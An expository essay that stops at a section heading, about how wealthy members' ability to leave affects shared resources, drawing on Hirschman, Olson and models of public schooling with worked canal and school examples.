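# Exit options of wealthy actors and their commitment to shared resources

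## What it means to leave a shared resource, with a worked example

An exit option is what a member of a group can get by leaving it. Exit options matter most when the group maintains a shared resource, such as an irrigation canal, a fishery or a public school, because these resources decay unless enough members pay for them or avoid overusing them. Some members can do without the resource because they earn money elsewhere or can afford a substitute, and they are often the wealthy members whose contributions the group most needs. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have argued about whether such people care less for shared resources and whether their leaving damages them. The evidence comes from villages, fishing fleets, school systems, laboratories and international organisations. The same question now arises for AI companies that sign voluntary safety agreements and could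 drop them.

### Shared resources and their upkeep

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner or provider can keep people from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good as neither rivalrous nor excludable. National defence, the standard example, protects everyone in a country at once, and nobody can withhold it from a single resident. A common-pool resource, such as a stock of fish, is just as hard to exclude people from, but it is rivalrous because the fish one boat catches are no longer available to others. Technology and law can move a good from one class to another. Radio broadcasts, for example, were a public good until it became practical to exclude listeners.

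In the broad sense that covers both classes, a shared resource is anything that several parties use or benefit from and that decays unless they maintain it or refrain from overusing it. Irrigation canals have features of both. In *Unequal Irrigators*, a review of research on how farmers manage irrigation together, Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson (2002) point out that canal water is rivalrous, as fish are, while cleaning the canal is close to a public good, since one villager's digging helps most of the others.

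Upkeep is the money, labour or restraint that members give to preserve the resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* similarly distinguishes giving up one's resources, as a military volunteer does, from constraining one's conduct, as a factory does when it limits its pollution. Restraint is harder to track than payment, because the accounts show when a member misses a payment but not when a fisher quietly stops limiting their catch.

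Free riding means enjoying a shared resource without contributing to it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If both pay, they split the cost and each gains 25. If only Bob pays, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so they get no station, although both would have preferred to pay and have one. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, which means that no one gains by changing course alone, whether or not the outcome is good.

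Contributing can also be an equilibrium if the resource fails completely when total contributions fall below a fixed threshold. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes an experiment in which two participants earned a group benefit only if they recycled 84 items between them. Contributions that exactly met the threshold formed a Nash equilibrium, because a participant who gave less would have lost the benefit and one who gave more would have gained nothing.

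A wealthy person can sometimes replace a shared resource with a private one. Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, imagine a coastal village facing rising seas. No resident can build a dam around the whole village alone, but a resident with enough money can build one around her own house. She is not free riding, because she takes nothing from what the others build, but she deprives them of resources they could have used. Gross and colleagues also say that people may free ride out of greed or out of fear that others will exploit them, but that greed for other people's contributions cannot explain a dam around one's own house.

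### Four acts that people call exit

Dowding and John, in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* (2008), distinguish three ways of leaving a public service: moving to another area, going to a private provider, and switching to a different public one. For those who stay, where the leaver goes often matters less than whether the leaver still uses the service and still pays for it.

When a farmer sinks a well, stops taking water from the canal and stops paying his levy, the other farmers lose his money and labour. Where water is scarce, they also gain the water he used to take.

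Parents who move their child to a private school usually go on paying taxes for the public one. The public school keeps their money and has one fewer pupil to teach, but it loses their pressure to improve, because they no longer have a child's education at stake when they decide whether to complain about bad teaching or campaign for a better budget. The economist Albert Hirschman called such efforts to improve things from within "voice". In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that voice was "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members left. His worry, as Dowding and John restate it, was that alert users would go and leave behind inert ones, who neither leave nor complain.

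A member may also stop contributing but keep the benefit, which is free riding and not, strictly speaking, leaving. The others lose that member's money or, where upkeep depends on restraint, that member's restraint. A boat that ignores the closed season, for example, keeps fishing the stock that the others are sparing. Withdrawal from a pure public good can hardly take any other form. A taxpayer may stop funding national defence but cannot stop benefiting from it without emigrating.

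Finally, a member may only threaten to leave. He still uses the resource and still pays, though perhaps less than before, so a count of members would not show an exit. But the threat weakens the others' bargaining position, and they have to offer him better terms and make up the difference themselves.

### A canal and a well

In this example, a canal needs 120 units of upkeep a year and runs dry if it gets less. It is worth 100 a year to one large farmer and 40 to each of three small ones, or 220 in all. The four share the cost in proportion to benefit, and they can close the sluice of anyone who does not pay. The large farmer's levy is 120 × 100/220, or 54.5, which leaves him a net gain of 45.5. Each small farmer pays 21.8 and nets 18.2.

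As long as nobody has another source of water, this arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, because a farmer who withheld his share would stop the canal and lose more than he saved. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because even the large farmer would not spend 120 by himself on water worth 100 to him.

Now suppose a driller offers the large farmer a private well that would give him the same water. He will leave the canal if the well costs less than his levy of 54.5 a year. At 60 a year, the well would net him 40, which is less than he gets from the canal, so he stays. At 45, it would net him 55, so he leaves.

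Upkeep of the canal still costs 120, because silt gathers whether three or four farmers draw from it. The three small farmers must now pay 40 each, which is all the water is worth to them, so if upkeep rose at all they would do better to let the canal silt up. The large farmer has gained 9.5, and the other three have lost 54.5 between them. The net loss is 45, the price of the well, because the four farmers together now spend 165 rather than 120 on the same water.

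| Situation | Large farmer pays | Large farmer nets | Each small farmer pays | Each small farmer nets | All four net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four share the canal | 54.5 | 45.5 | 21.8 | 18.2 | 100 |
| Large farmer leaves for a well at 45 | 45 (for the well) | 55 | 40 | 0 | 55 |
| Large farmer takes canal water without paying | 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Large farmer stays and his levy falls by 10 | 44.5 | 55.5 | 25.2 | 14.8 | 100 |

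If the small farmers could not close his sluice, the large farmer would do even better by free riding than by leaving. The small farmers would lose 54.5 units either way. If he free rode, all of that would go to him, whereas leaving means spending 45 units on a second supply of water that the group did not need.

The large farmer's decision also depends on how the farmers share the cost. Had they split it equally, at 30 each, he would have netted 70 and a well at 45 would not have interested him. The small farmers would have netted 10 each, much less than under the proportional levy but still a gain. So requiring those who benefit more to contribute more also gives them more reason to drill their own wells. Even so, in the South Indian villages that Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson discuss, sharing maintenance labour in proportion to landholding generally went together with better cooperation.

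The damage that leaving would do to a shared resource discourages free riders from leaving. *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?* (Angulo, 2026) uses the example of emergency radio relays after an earthquake. The value of the service equals the number of relays in the largest connected group, and the operators divide its running cost. An operator who switches off her relay stops paying but can still use whatever network survives, so she will pay no more than the value, to her, of the service that her departure would destroy. If eight relays form a ring, any departure leaves seven connected, so each operator will pay at most one unit and the group can raise eight. If they form a line, the departure of a relay in the middle leaves only four connected. The limits then run from one unit at the ends to four in the middle, and the group can raise twenty. The group can raise more in the line,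 which is more fragile, because most operators would lose more of the service by leaving.

The risk of ruining a shared resource does not keep a member from leaving if he has a private substitute. If the large farmer leaves, the canal may be ruined, but he will still have water from his well. The others can therefore charge him no more than the well costs, however much his leaving would harm them.

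### The threat to drill

The large farmer may not need to drill. Suppose he tells the others that he has an offer at 45 and asks for a cut of 10 in his levy. If they agree, he stays, pays 44.5 and nets 55.5, half a unit more than the well would give him. Each small farmer's bill rises from 21.8 to 25.2, leaving a net of 14.8. That is less than they had before the driller came, but far more than they would have if the large farmer had left.

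A cut of 10 is just above 9.5, the smallest that would keep him. The small farmers could accept a much larger one, because they net nothing without him and so would be no worse off excusing him from the whole 54.5 than letting him leave. Any cut from 9.5 to 54.5 leaves both sides at least as well off as his exit would, and the cut they settle on depends on how well each side bargains.

It also depends on what the small farmers know. If a well costs 60, he would lose by carrying out his threat, but farmers who have not seen the driller's price may still give way. The cut has an advantage over exit because nobody pays for a second water supply and the four together still net 100, but the three with the least bear its entire cost.

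### What the example leaves open

Several of the figures above were chosen to make exit harmful, and with different figures the harm would shrink or disappear. The small farmers would be no worse off after the large farmer left if they could use the water he no longer draws and it raised the canal's value to each of them by 18.2. They would also be no worse off if a canal that served fewer fields needed 54.5 less upkeep.

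In actual groups, leaving can help or harm those who stay. Patients who go private relieve crowding in public hospitals, while an influential member who quits a knowledge-sharing group takes expertise away from it. Both examples come from *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a population whose members could contribute to a common pool, take from it without contributing, contribute and also pay to punish non-contributors, or leave for a fixed payoff. When leavers had no effect on the pool, punishers came to dominate once the pool multiplied contributions by at least 2. A multiplier of about 1.4 was enough when each leaver added something to the pool, but it had to be above 3 when each leaver did damage.

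Help from leavers could also backfire in the simulation. When the payoff for leaving was only moderate, a large enough gift from the leavers made staying without contributing more profitable than leaving, and non-contributors took over the whole population.

Wealth alone does not determine who leaves. A large farmer can better afford a well, but he also has the most to lose if the canal fails. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a member with a big enough stake will provide the group's shared good even if he has to pay for all of it. If the canal were worth 130 to the large farmer and he had no other water, he would pay the full 120. But if he could get the well for 45, he would still leave. In the field studies, Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson found many cases in which the richer or larger users abandoned a resource, and others in which the poorer ones did. We still need to explain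 when the better-off leave and when their leaving harms the rest.

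## 1956 to 1993: Hirschman on leaving and complaining

In the 1950s two American economists argued that people improve public services by leaving them. Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) addressed an old problem in public finance. A government cannot rely on asking residents how much they want a public good, because anyone who expects to be taxed according to their answer has a reason to understate it. Tiebout looked instead at where people choose to live. If there are many towns with different mixes of schools, policing and taxes, each household will settle in the one that suits it best, and a town that gives poor value will lose residents. The argument depends on the strong assumptions that households know what every town offers and can move freely, that their income does not depend on where they live, and that one town's services do not affect its neighbours.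 The assumption of free movement leaves out households that want to leave but cannot afford to.

Milton Friedman made a similar case for schools. In a 1955 essay and again in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he proposed that governments give parents a voucher to spend at any approved school. Parents who disliked a school could then withdraw their child, which Friedman thought would express their views more directly than "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman quoted the passage in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* as an example of economists' bias towards exit, and replied that the direct way to express a view is to express it.

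Hirschman asked what happens to a service when its most demanding users can go elsewhere, whereas Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) concerned members who stay. If one member's stake is big enough, she will pay for a shared good alone, and the others will benefit for free. Suppose each unit of a shared good costs 10, and successive units are worth 40, 30, 18 and 12 to the group. A member who receives half of every benefit gains 20 from the first unit, 15 from the second and 9 from the third, so she buys two units and stops. A member who receives a tenth gains at most 4 from any unit and buys none. The large member pays the whole bill of 20, while the others get benefits worth 35 for nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The group also ends up with only two units, although all four would have been worth their cost.

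### The railway that did not improve

Hirschman came to the question in Nigeria, where he studied development projects in the 1960s. The state railway was losing freight to trucks, even peanuts, which travelled some 800 miles from the north to the ports, a distance over which trains should have had the advantage. The railway had not improved, although competition of the kind that Tiebout and Friedman recommended should have forced it to. Hirschman argued that lost revenue did not frighten the managers because they could draw on the public treasury. An outcry from shippers might have frightened them, but the shippers who suffered most from bad service, and who would have complained loudest, had already switched to trucks.

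From this case he built a general account of how organisations recover from decline. Discontented customers or members leave (exit) or complain (voice), and the organisation recovers if its managers feel the effect. Labaree (2000), in *No Exit*, a chapter on American public schools, adapts a fourfold table from Hirschman's book to show how this process can fail. Some organisations respond mainly to exit and others to voice, but their failures may provoke either. A shop responds to exit because it watches its sales, and its unhappy customers do shop elsewhere. Public schools respond to voice because voters elect their boards and approve their budgets. Yet the most dissatisfied parents, who are often also the most politically influential, tend to leave. Since the schools keep their funding when this happens, they have little reason to change.

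### Why the most demanding leave first

Hirschman argued that price rises and declines in quality drive away different customers. A price rise costs every customer the same amount, so the ones who stop buying are those who were barely getting their money's worth. A decline in quality hurts customers more the more they care about quality, and those who care most may have been the most satisfied before the decline.

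An invented example shows how the order of departure can reverse. A school of quality 10 charges 30, and a better school of quality 12 charges 65. Anna values each point of quality at 10, and Ben values it at 4. Clara also values it at 10, but she cannot spend more than 50. The table gives each parent's net benefit, which is the value of the schooling minus the fee. A parent who uses neither school has a net benefit of zero.

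| Parent | First school at the start | After its fee rises by 12 | After its quality falls by 2 | Better school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 58 | 50 | 55 |
| Ben | 10 | −2 | 2 | −17 |
| Clara | 70 | 58 | 50 | out of reach |

When the fee rises, Ben withdraws his child, while Anna and Clara stay. When quality falls instead, Anna moves to the better school and Ben stays. The two-point fall is as bad as a fee increase of 20 for Anna, but only 8 for Ben. Clara has lost as much as Anna and would leave if she could.

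The reversal depends on the better school being available. Hirschman stated that the most quality-conscious customers leave quickly when they can find a better substitute at a higher price. If the only alternative were cheaper and worse, Anna would stay and complain.

In this argument, the people who care most about quality want to leave first, but only those with enough money can. Wealth and concern for quality often go together, since people with more money will usually pay more for the same improvement. But some people who care about quality cannot afford to leave. A declining school in a poor district may therefore keep many parents like Clara, who have good reason to complain. Whether a school board listens to them may depend on the time, education and contacts that wealth also tends to bring.

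Hirschman's 1970 book concentrated on taste, but he gave wealth more weight in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). He wrote that differences in income and wealth make people unequally able to vote with their feet. He added that racial discrimination made this inequality worse in the United States, and that unequal access to exit had contributed to the partial ruin of the big cities.

### Public schools and their loudest parents

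Hirschman used schools to answer Friedman. He granted that losing the children of quality-conscious parents may give a declining public school some push to improve, but he thought this mattered much less than losing the parents, who would have fought the decline. If a private school's teaching deteriorates, its parents have no better school to move to, so they complain, and the school is more likely to recover. Private schools would therefore maintain their quality while public schools kept declining.

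Parents' departures can also lower a school's quality directly, because pupils affect one another's education. Wilson (2008), in *Exit, Voice and Quality in the English Education Sector*, applies Hirschman's term "quality maker" to this situation, where a person's exit makes the service worse for those who stay. English league tables long reported raw examination results, such as the share of pupils with at least five good passes. A school that loses able pupils does worse on such a measure even if its teaching has not changed, so it looks worse to parents who later consult the table.

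Wilson's main point is that how much demanding parents help others depends on what they demand. If they press a school to teach every pupil more effectively, even parents who never complain will benefit. But the studies she reviews find that parents also choose schools for their ethos, for how well children like their own do there, and for the social and ethnic mix. Parents disagree about these things, so a change that satisfies one group may be a decline for another. Wilson therefore argues that choice and voice may reinforce each other for only some parents.

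Magness describes an extreme case in *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*. In 1959 the public schools of Charlottesville, Virginia, were under court orders to desegregate, and many vocal white parents were using their influence to prevent it. The school system's attorney, John S. Battle Jr., was a segregationist, but he opposed proposed state grants to help these parents pay for private schools. He warned them in a speech that any desk a white child gave up might go to a Black child. Magness concludes that the public schools would have gained from the departure of their most active parents. The speech is good evidence that Battle feared exit, but the gain to the schools is conjecture, and Magness acknowledges that segregated private schools persisted in Virginia for a decade or more.

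### Managers who are glad to see critics go

Hirschman described a lazy monopoly, whose managers want a quiet life more than high profits, unlike the monopoly economists usually worry about, which overcharges people who have nowhere else to go. A little competition helps such managers by drawing away their most troublesome customers. In his example of an electricity company in a poor country, the customers who can least tolerate power cuts eventually move away or install generators, and the company carries on as before with those who put up with the cuts. He called the result "an exploitation of the poor by the lazy", which reverses Olson's phrase. Olson described small members of a group living off the large one, whereas in Hirschman's example the small customers suffer because the large ones have left or bought generators.

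Governments have used the same device deliberately. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. Colombia once paid its former presidents in dollars if they lived abroad and the same number of pesos if they lived at home, when a dollar was worth five to ten pesos.

The lazy monopoly is a danger only where managers don't depend on revenue from customers. If the electricity company had to support itself from sales, it would lose income whenever a customer switched to a generator, and exit would work much as Friedman expected. Many shared resources fall between these cases. The villagers in the previous section's canal example feel the loss of the large farmer's levy at once, but they have no treasury to replace it and may be unable to improve the canal without him. Hirschman similarly argued that a firm needs some customers to leave, so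 that it learns something is wrong, and others to stay long enough to give it time and money to recover.

### Loyalty, and goods that nobody can leave

Voice takes longer than exit. A member must find others who agree, work out what to ask for and wait for an answer, and she may leave before this is done. Loyalty, which Hirschman defined as a special attachment to an organisation, delays her departure. He thought loyalty was most useful where it looks least reasonable, as when a rival organisation is very similar and only slightly better. Without loyalty, members would switch at the first small decline, and nobody would stay to reverse the decline.

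A large entry fee or a hard initiation can have a similar effect. A member who joined this way is slow to admit that the organisation has declined, because that would mean she had wasted her money or effort. Hirschman therefore expected her to stay silent longer than other members. Once she did recognise the decline, he expected her to fight harder than they would to make the organisation worth what she had put into joining it.

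More loyalty does not always mean more influence, however. Managers pay attention to a complaint partly because the person making it might leave, and they can safely ignore someone who never will. Wilson notes that being able to leave gives people's complaints more force, even though it makes them less willing to complain. Hirschman did not say how many alternatives would best balance these two effects, and the number probably differs between organisations.

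Exit is also limited when the good is public. A parent may take her child out of the public schools, stop attending their meetings and vote against their budget, but she will still hire their graduates and live among voters they taught. Hirschman concluded that she can stop contributing to public education but cannot stop consuming it. A member may therefore reasonably stay in a declining organisation if her leaving would make it worse and she would still have to live with the result.

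Labaree argues that loyalty to the public schools is the rational choice for every citizen, with or without children in them, because nobody can escape the effects of public schooling. This follows for citizens collectively but is doubtful for any individual. A parent will benefit from a better-educated public whether or not she campaigns for it, so she has a free rider's reason to leave the campaigning to others.

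Hirschman saw that the same reasoning could excuse people who ought to leave. An official who disagrees with her government may tell herself that the policy would be even worse without her. The more damage a government can do, the better this excuse sounds. Hirschman had in mind the members of Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Since they could not escape the consequences of the war, their real choice was to argue from within the government or to resign and argue in public.

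### Barry's objection and the tests

The political philosopher Brian Barry reviewed the book in 1974 and objected that exit and voice are not true alternatives, because a member decides separately whether to leave and whether to speak. Hirschman was interested in members who stay and complain or leave in silence, but a member can also complain as she leaves, or stay and say nothing. Barry also called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler". If a member stays despite strong reasons to leave, a theorist can say that she must have been loyal, and no observation can disprove it.

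Much like Barry, Hirschman came to describe exit and voice as responses that do not exclude each other, in his dictionary entry *Exit and voice* (2008). People may still complain less when they can leave, which researchers can test. Researchers can also meet the objection about loyalty by measuring loyalty separately from the decision to stay.

In an early test, *Governmental Fragmentation versus Consolidation* (1989), William Lyons and David Lowery surveyed residents of matched neighbourhoods in two Kentucky cities. Louisville was divided among many local governments, as Tiebout's theory recommends, and Lexington had a single one. Louisville residents were no better informed about their services and no more satisfied with them. One weakness of such comparisons is that people who live among many small governments may differ in other ways from people who do not.

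An experiment can remove that weakness by randomly varying how many alternatives people have. In *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, James and John (2021) asked 1,528 British adults to read a story about their family doctor's practice. The practice had been outstanding, but its service had fallen sharply, and an independent inspector had confirmed the decline. A third of the participants read that there was no other practice within five miles, a third that there was one, and a third that there were four. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to complain alone and to complain with other patients.

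If an available exit weakens voice, people with no alternative should have complained most. James and John also tested whether people with a single alternative would complain most, because a practice with no competitors has no reason to listen. The groups did not differ significantly in either kind of complaint, although with about 500 people in each, the experiment could have detected a difference of roughly 0.18 standard deviations. Loyalty made no difference either, whether James and John measured it by years with the same doctor or by how rarely people switched providers of other services.

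The practice's reaction mattered much more. In a second random split, half the participants read that the practice had acknowledged the problem and promised to improve, and the rest read that it had not responded. That response raised satisfaction by 3.30 points on the scale. Among the 1,022 people who had somewhere else to go, it lowered the intention to leave by 1.13 points. Both effects tended to be larger among more loyal patients. A survey that followed the same people over time had already suggested that responses matter. Dowding and John found in 2012 that users who received no answer to a complaint were less satisfied and more likely to leave.

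James and John do not claim to have refuted Hirschman. They point out that many British patients have little real choice of doctor and may not have taken the invented alternatives seriously. Participants in London, where practices are closer together, did respond to the number of alternatives, but a result for one subgroup among many comparisons is weak evidence. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and in practice they might have neither left nor complained.

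The experiment also left out two parts of Hirschman's argument. Everyone who answered was still a patient, so it could not show what a practice loses when its most insistent patients leave. Every alternative was also free, so rich and poor participants had the same means to leave, whereas in Hirschman's example of schools the better substitute costs more.

Household water in Nigerian cities is closer to that case, because people often pay for an alternative when the public supply fails. Acey's preliminary results in *Neighbourhood effects and household responses to water supply problems in Nigerian cities* show that households' strategies in Lagos and Benin vary with the range, cost and quality of nearby alternatives. Exit was also more common relative to voice in neighbourhoods with more urban migrants and more rented flats. Tenants and newcomers have put less into a neighbourhood and can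 expect to gain less from improving it, though they are not generally the richest residents. The finding is a correlation, and the existing water supply may also have affected who lives in each neighbourhood.

### Hirschman's revisions

In an essay printed in 1980, Hirschman explained that his first account of voice had assumed exit was free unless loyalty stood in the way, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. The American student protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, persuaded him that people may find protest rewarding in itself. If so, members will sometimes speak up even when they could leave the work to others, and voice is less fragile than the book implied.

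In his 1978 essay on the state, Hirschman made wealth central. He began with small societies in the forests of Brazil and central Africa, where people who fell out with a chief joined or founded another band. Land was free, so anyone could leave. He suggested that this was one reason such societies never developed a state, and also why they developed little politics, since people who can leave have little need to argue.

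In eighteenth-century Europe, exit became available mainly to people with movable wealth. Merchants could send their money abroad by bill of exchange, while landowners could not move their land. Montesquieu welcomed this as a check on kings, who could no longer seize fortunes at will. Adam Smith wrote that the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world" and would leave a country that taxed him oppressively.

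Hirschman thought that the same freedom had become a menace by the 1970s. Wealthy citizens were moving their capital abroad to escape taxes on their privileges or to stop reforms that would have spread the gains from growth, and even the threat of this made reform harder. He expected it to do less harm in the largest economies, where capitalists had no better place to go and would instead use their voice, campaigning for capitalism and conceding reforms to preserve it. He cited Victorian England and the twentieth-century United States, but admitted that the model did not fit an important group of small countries. The damage also depends on what a government is trying to do, and the figures may not show whether capital is fleeing confiscation or a fair tax.

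Poorer people's departures had other effects. In the decades before 1914, millions of Europeans emigrated while many of their governments extended the vote. Hirschman conjectured that emigration made it safer for rulers to share power because many of the discontented had left. In Italy, emigration and the socialist vote had moved in opposite directions. Emigration from Ireland later reached 15 per thousand residents a year in the late 1950s. The country responded as a well-run firm might to losing customers, adopting a national plan in 1958 to develop the economy. Departures fell in the 1960s, although Hirschman left open whether the plan or Britain's weaker economy was responsible. East Germany responded to a similar outflow by building the Berlin Wall in 1961.

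East Germany was the hardest case for Hirschman's original theory. For most of the country's history, flight to the West had removed people who might have led an opposition, and the government expelled some of its critics to weaken opposition further. In 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria and tens of thousands of East Germans left, but the demonstrations at home grew. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman argued that exit and protest had brought down the regime together, after decades in which each had mostly taken the place of the other.

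He argued that this happened because leaving had become public. People who had each decided privately to go ended up in crowds at embassies and railway stations, where everyone could see how many they were. This alarmed citizens who had meant to stay, including some who had been loyal to the state, and they went into the streets to demand changes. Marchers in Leipzig switched from chanting that they wanted out to chanting that they were staying.

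Later work suggests that this happens only up to a point. The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim, in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003), compared emigration and protest across East German districts in 1989. Protest rose with emigration at first, because departures made discontent visible, but it weakened where so many people had left that the networks needed to organise it had begun to break down.

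## 1974 to 2009: Models of public services with private alternatives

Hirschman worried about what public schools lose when their most demanding parents leave. From the 1970s, economists built mathematical models of these departures to work out how much a community will spend on a school or health service if its richer members buy a private substitute but still have to pay tax. The models reduce voice to a vote on the tax and leave out other forms, such as a parent's complaint to the head teacher. This simplification lets economists calculate when those who stay are worse off.

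### Ten households and a school

Suppose ten households each have one child and pay 10 a year in tax for a public school. The school has 100 to spend, or 10 per pupil. The two richest households then move their children to a private school but still owe the tax, so the public school has the same 100 for eight pupils, and spending per pupil rises to 12.5.

The two households that left the school now get nothing for their tax and want it lowered. If the town votes to cut it to 8 per household, the school collects 80, which is again 10 per pupil. Spending per pupil drops below its starting level only if the tax falls below 8.

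| Situation | Tax per household | School's income | Pupils | Spending per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten use the school | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Two leave but still pay | 10 | 100 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Two leave and the tax falls to 8 | 8 | 80 | 8 | 10 |
| Two leave and the tax falls to 6 | 6 | 60 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Two leave and stop paying | 10 (from eight households) | 80 | 8 | 10 |

Even when the tax falls below 8, the parents who stay get some compensation because they pay less tax too. If they value each unit of school spending at 2, their net benefit starts at 10 and drops below that only when the tax is under about 6.7.

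If the leavers stop paying altogether, spending per pupil returns to 10 and those who stay are no better or worse off, because the school's costs depend only on the number of pupils. The canal in the earlier example, by contrast, cost 120 however many farmers used it. Real schools have both kinds of cost. Suppose 40 of the school's 100 goes on a building, whose cost is fixed. Teaching then gets 6 per pupil at the start, 7.5 if the leavers keep paying and 5 if they stop, and the tax below which pupils lose rises from 8 to 8.8.

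The harm to those who stay depends on whether those who leave keep paying and whether they keep voting for a good school. The economists' models differ mainly in their assumptions about voting.

### How opting out can help the poor

*Public provision of private goods and the redistribution of income* (Besley and Coate, 1991) models a policy designed to make the rich opt out of a public service. A government wants to help the poor but cannot easily find out who is poor, so it offers everyone a free service of modest quality and charges everyone the same tax. The rich want something better and buy it privately, leaving only the poor to use the free service.

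The transfer can be calculated from the account of the model in *Conditional cash transfers, public provision of private goods, and income redistribution* (Gahvari and de Mattos, 2004). If a share π of the population is poor and a service used only by the poor costs c per user, a tax of πc per head will fund it. Each poor person pays πc for a service that costs c, and the rich cover the rest. In the example above, eight of the ten households use the school, so a place that costs 10 requires a tax of 8 from every household, and each user receives 2 more than it pays. Even a tax that takes the same amount from rich and poor therefore redistributes income if the rich don't use the service it funds.

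This works only if the quality of the public service is low enough to put off the rich and nobody can top it up. If rich parents could take a free school place and pay for extra teaching, they would stay in the public system and the transfer would disappear. The method can also be wasteful. At most levels of quality, the poor would prefer the same net transfer in cash, so that they could choose a better or cheaper service. Gahvari and de Mattos show that the government can avoid this loss by attaching a cash payment or a charge to the use of the service. Brazil's Bolsa-Escola programme, for example, paid families a monthly stipend for each child enrolled in a public school.

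In Besley and Coate's model, the government sets the quality and the tax, and the rich cannot vote against paying for a service they don't use.

### Why majority voting can fail

Majority voting is predictable when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The median voter's favourite level then defeats any other. But Stiglitz (1974), in *The demand for education in public and private school systems*, pointed out that preferences need not be single-peaked if voters can buy private schooling, and that majority voting may then have no equilibrium. According to Lasram and Laussel (2017), in *The determination of Public Tuition Fees in a Mixed Education System*, Yoram Barzel had noticed the problem a year before Stiglitz, in a numerical example where the richest of seven income groups chose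 private schools.

A rich household may prefer a generously funded public school most. Its second choice may be a minimally funded one, because the household could use a private school and pay little tax. A moderately funded public school is the worst of the three, since the household would pay substantial tax for a school it would not use.

Suppose one such household votes with two others on whether school spending should be low, medium or high. The poor household prefers low spending, then medium, then high. The middle-income household prefers medium, then high, then low. The rich household prefers high, then low, then medium. The poor and rich households vote for low over medium, the poor and middle-income households vote for medium over high, and the middle-income and rich households vote for high over low. Whatever level the town chooses, two of the three households will prefer another.

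Such cycles are not inevitable. Glomm and Ravikumar (1998), in *Opting out of publicly provided services*, found conditions under which one tax rate defeats all others in a vote. In their model, households differ only in income, an income tax pays for a service that is free to all, and any household can buy a private one instead. Lasram and Laussel explain that the main condition is that the extra tax people would accept for a better public service falls as income rises. The household with the median income then decides the vote.

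That condition can hold even though richer parents usually want better schools. Under a proportional income tax, a household with twice the income pays twice as much for the same improvement. If this higher price outweighs richer households' greater demand for schooling, they will want a lower tax even while they use the public schools. Switching to private school only strengthens that preference, so the household with the median income is still the median voter.

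### Rich and poor against the middle

Epple and Romano (1996) considered two opposite cases in *Ends against the middle*. In the one more troubling for public schools, demand for schooling rises so strongly with income that richer users of public schools want to spend more on them, despite paying more of the cost. This happens, roughly, when a 1 per cent rise in income increases demand by more than a 1 per cent rise in price reduces it. Epple and Romano later cited several studies in support of this assumption.

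When a household moves to a private school, it goes from wanting some of the highest public school spending to wanting the lowest. It votes with the poorest households, which use the public school but would rather have more money for other things. Middle-income households, which depend on the public school and want it to be good, vote against both groups.

In the ten-household town, this lets two households change the tax by leaving the school. The households are numbered from 1, the poorest, to 10, the richest. If all of them used the school, the tax would settle between the levels that households 5 and 6 want. After households 9 and 10 leave, they join households 1, 2 and 3 in favouring a lower tax, while households 4 to 8 want a higher one. The tax then settles between the levels that households 3 and 4 want, so it reflects the wishes of poorer households than before.

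Bearse, Cardak and colleagues (2013), in *Why do Education Vouchers Fail at the Ballot Box?*, fitted this model to American data for 1989. When they matched it to household incomes and public spending per pupil, 12 per cent of households in the model opted out, which agrees with school enrolment figures. With that many households opting out, the decisive household is at the 38th percentile of income rather than the 50th. The tax is lower than the median household would like, but it also funds fewer pupils.

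Epple and Romano proved less for this case than for the first. A stable result requires an even split between the two sides, but an even split does not guarantee stability. A quite different tax might still win a majority, and the cycle Stiglitz described could recur.

The same model helps explain why poorer voters may prefer the rich to stay outside the public system. Bearse and colleagues compared that system with a scheme, similar to Friedman's, that gives every child an equal voucher. For the same tax, children already in public schools would get less, because the money would also have to cover the 12 per cent of children in private schools. In the ten-household town, each public-school pupil now has 12.5, but an equal voucher would be worth 10. Vouchers lost the vote in the fitted model, but they would have won if everyone had started in public schools.

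A smaller voucher, which only private-school parents receive, can have the opposite effect. If the town keeps its tax at 10 and offers 5 to any household that goes private, the two that have already left collect 10 in total, which leaves the school 90 for eight pupils, or 11.25 each. If one more household leaves, spending per pupil rises to 12.1. If two leave instead of one, it rises to 13.3, and those who stay are better off than they were without the voucher, when it was 12.5.

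Epple and Romano (2012), in *On The Political Economy Of Educational Vouchers*, found that voters would adopt such a voucher only if incomes were fairly equal, because otherwise too much of the money would go to rich families who would have paid for private school anyway. Their model predicted no voucher for the United States and a substantial one for Denmark, which has a national scheme. In 2000, California's voters rejected a proposal of this kind, which offered about half of what the state's public schools spent per pupil. Epple and Romano do not treat these cases as proof, since voters also consider things other than the cost.

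In all these models, households must choose either public or private school. The results change if people can add to a public service without leaving it. Epple and Romano (1996), in *Public Provision of Private Goods*, showed that a majority would prefer public provision with private supplements to either a purely public or a purely private system, and that total spending would be higher than under either. A parent who hires a tutor privately replaces only part of what the school does and still has a child enrolled there.

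### When the rich have more political weight

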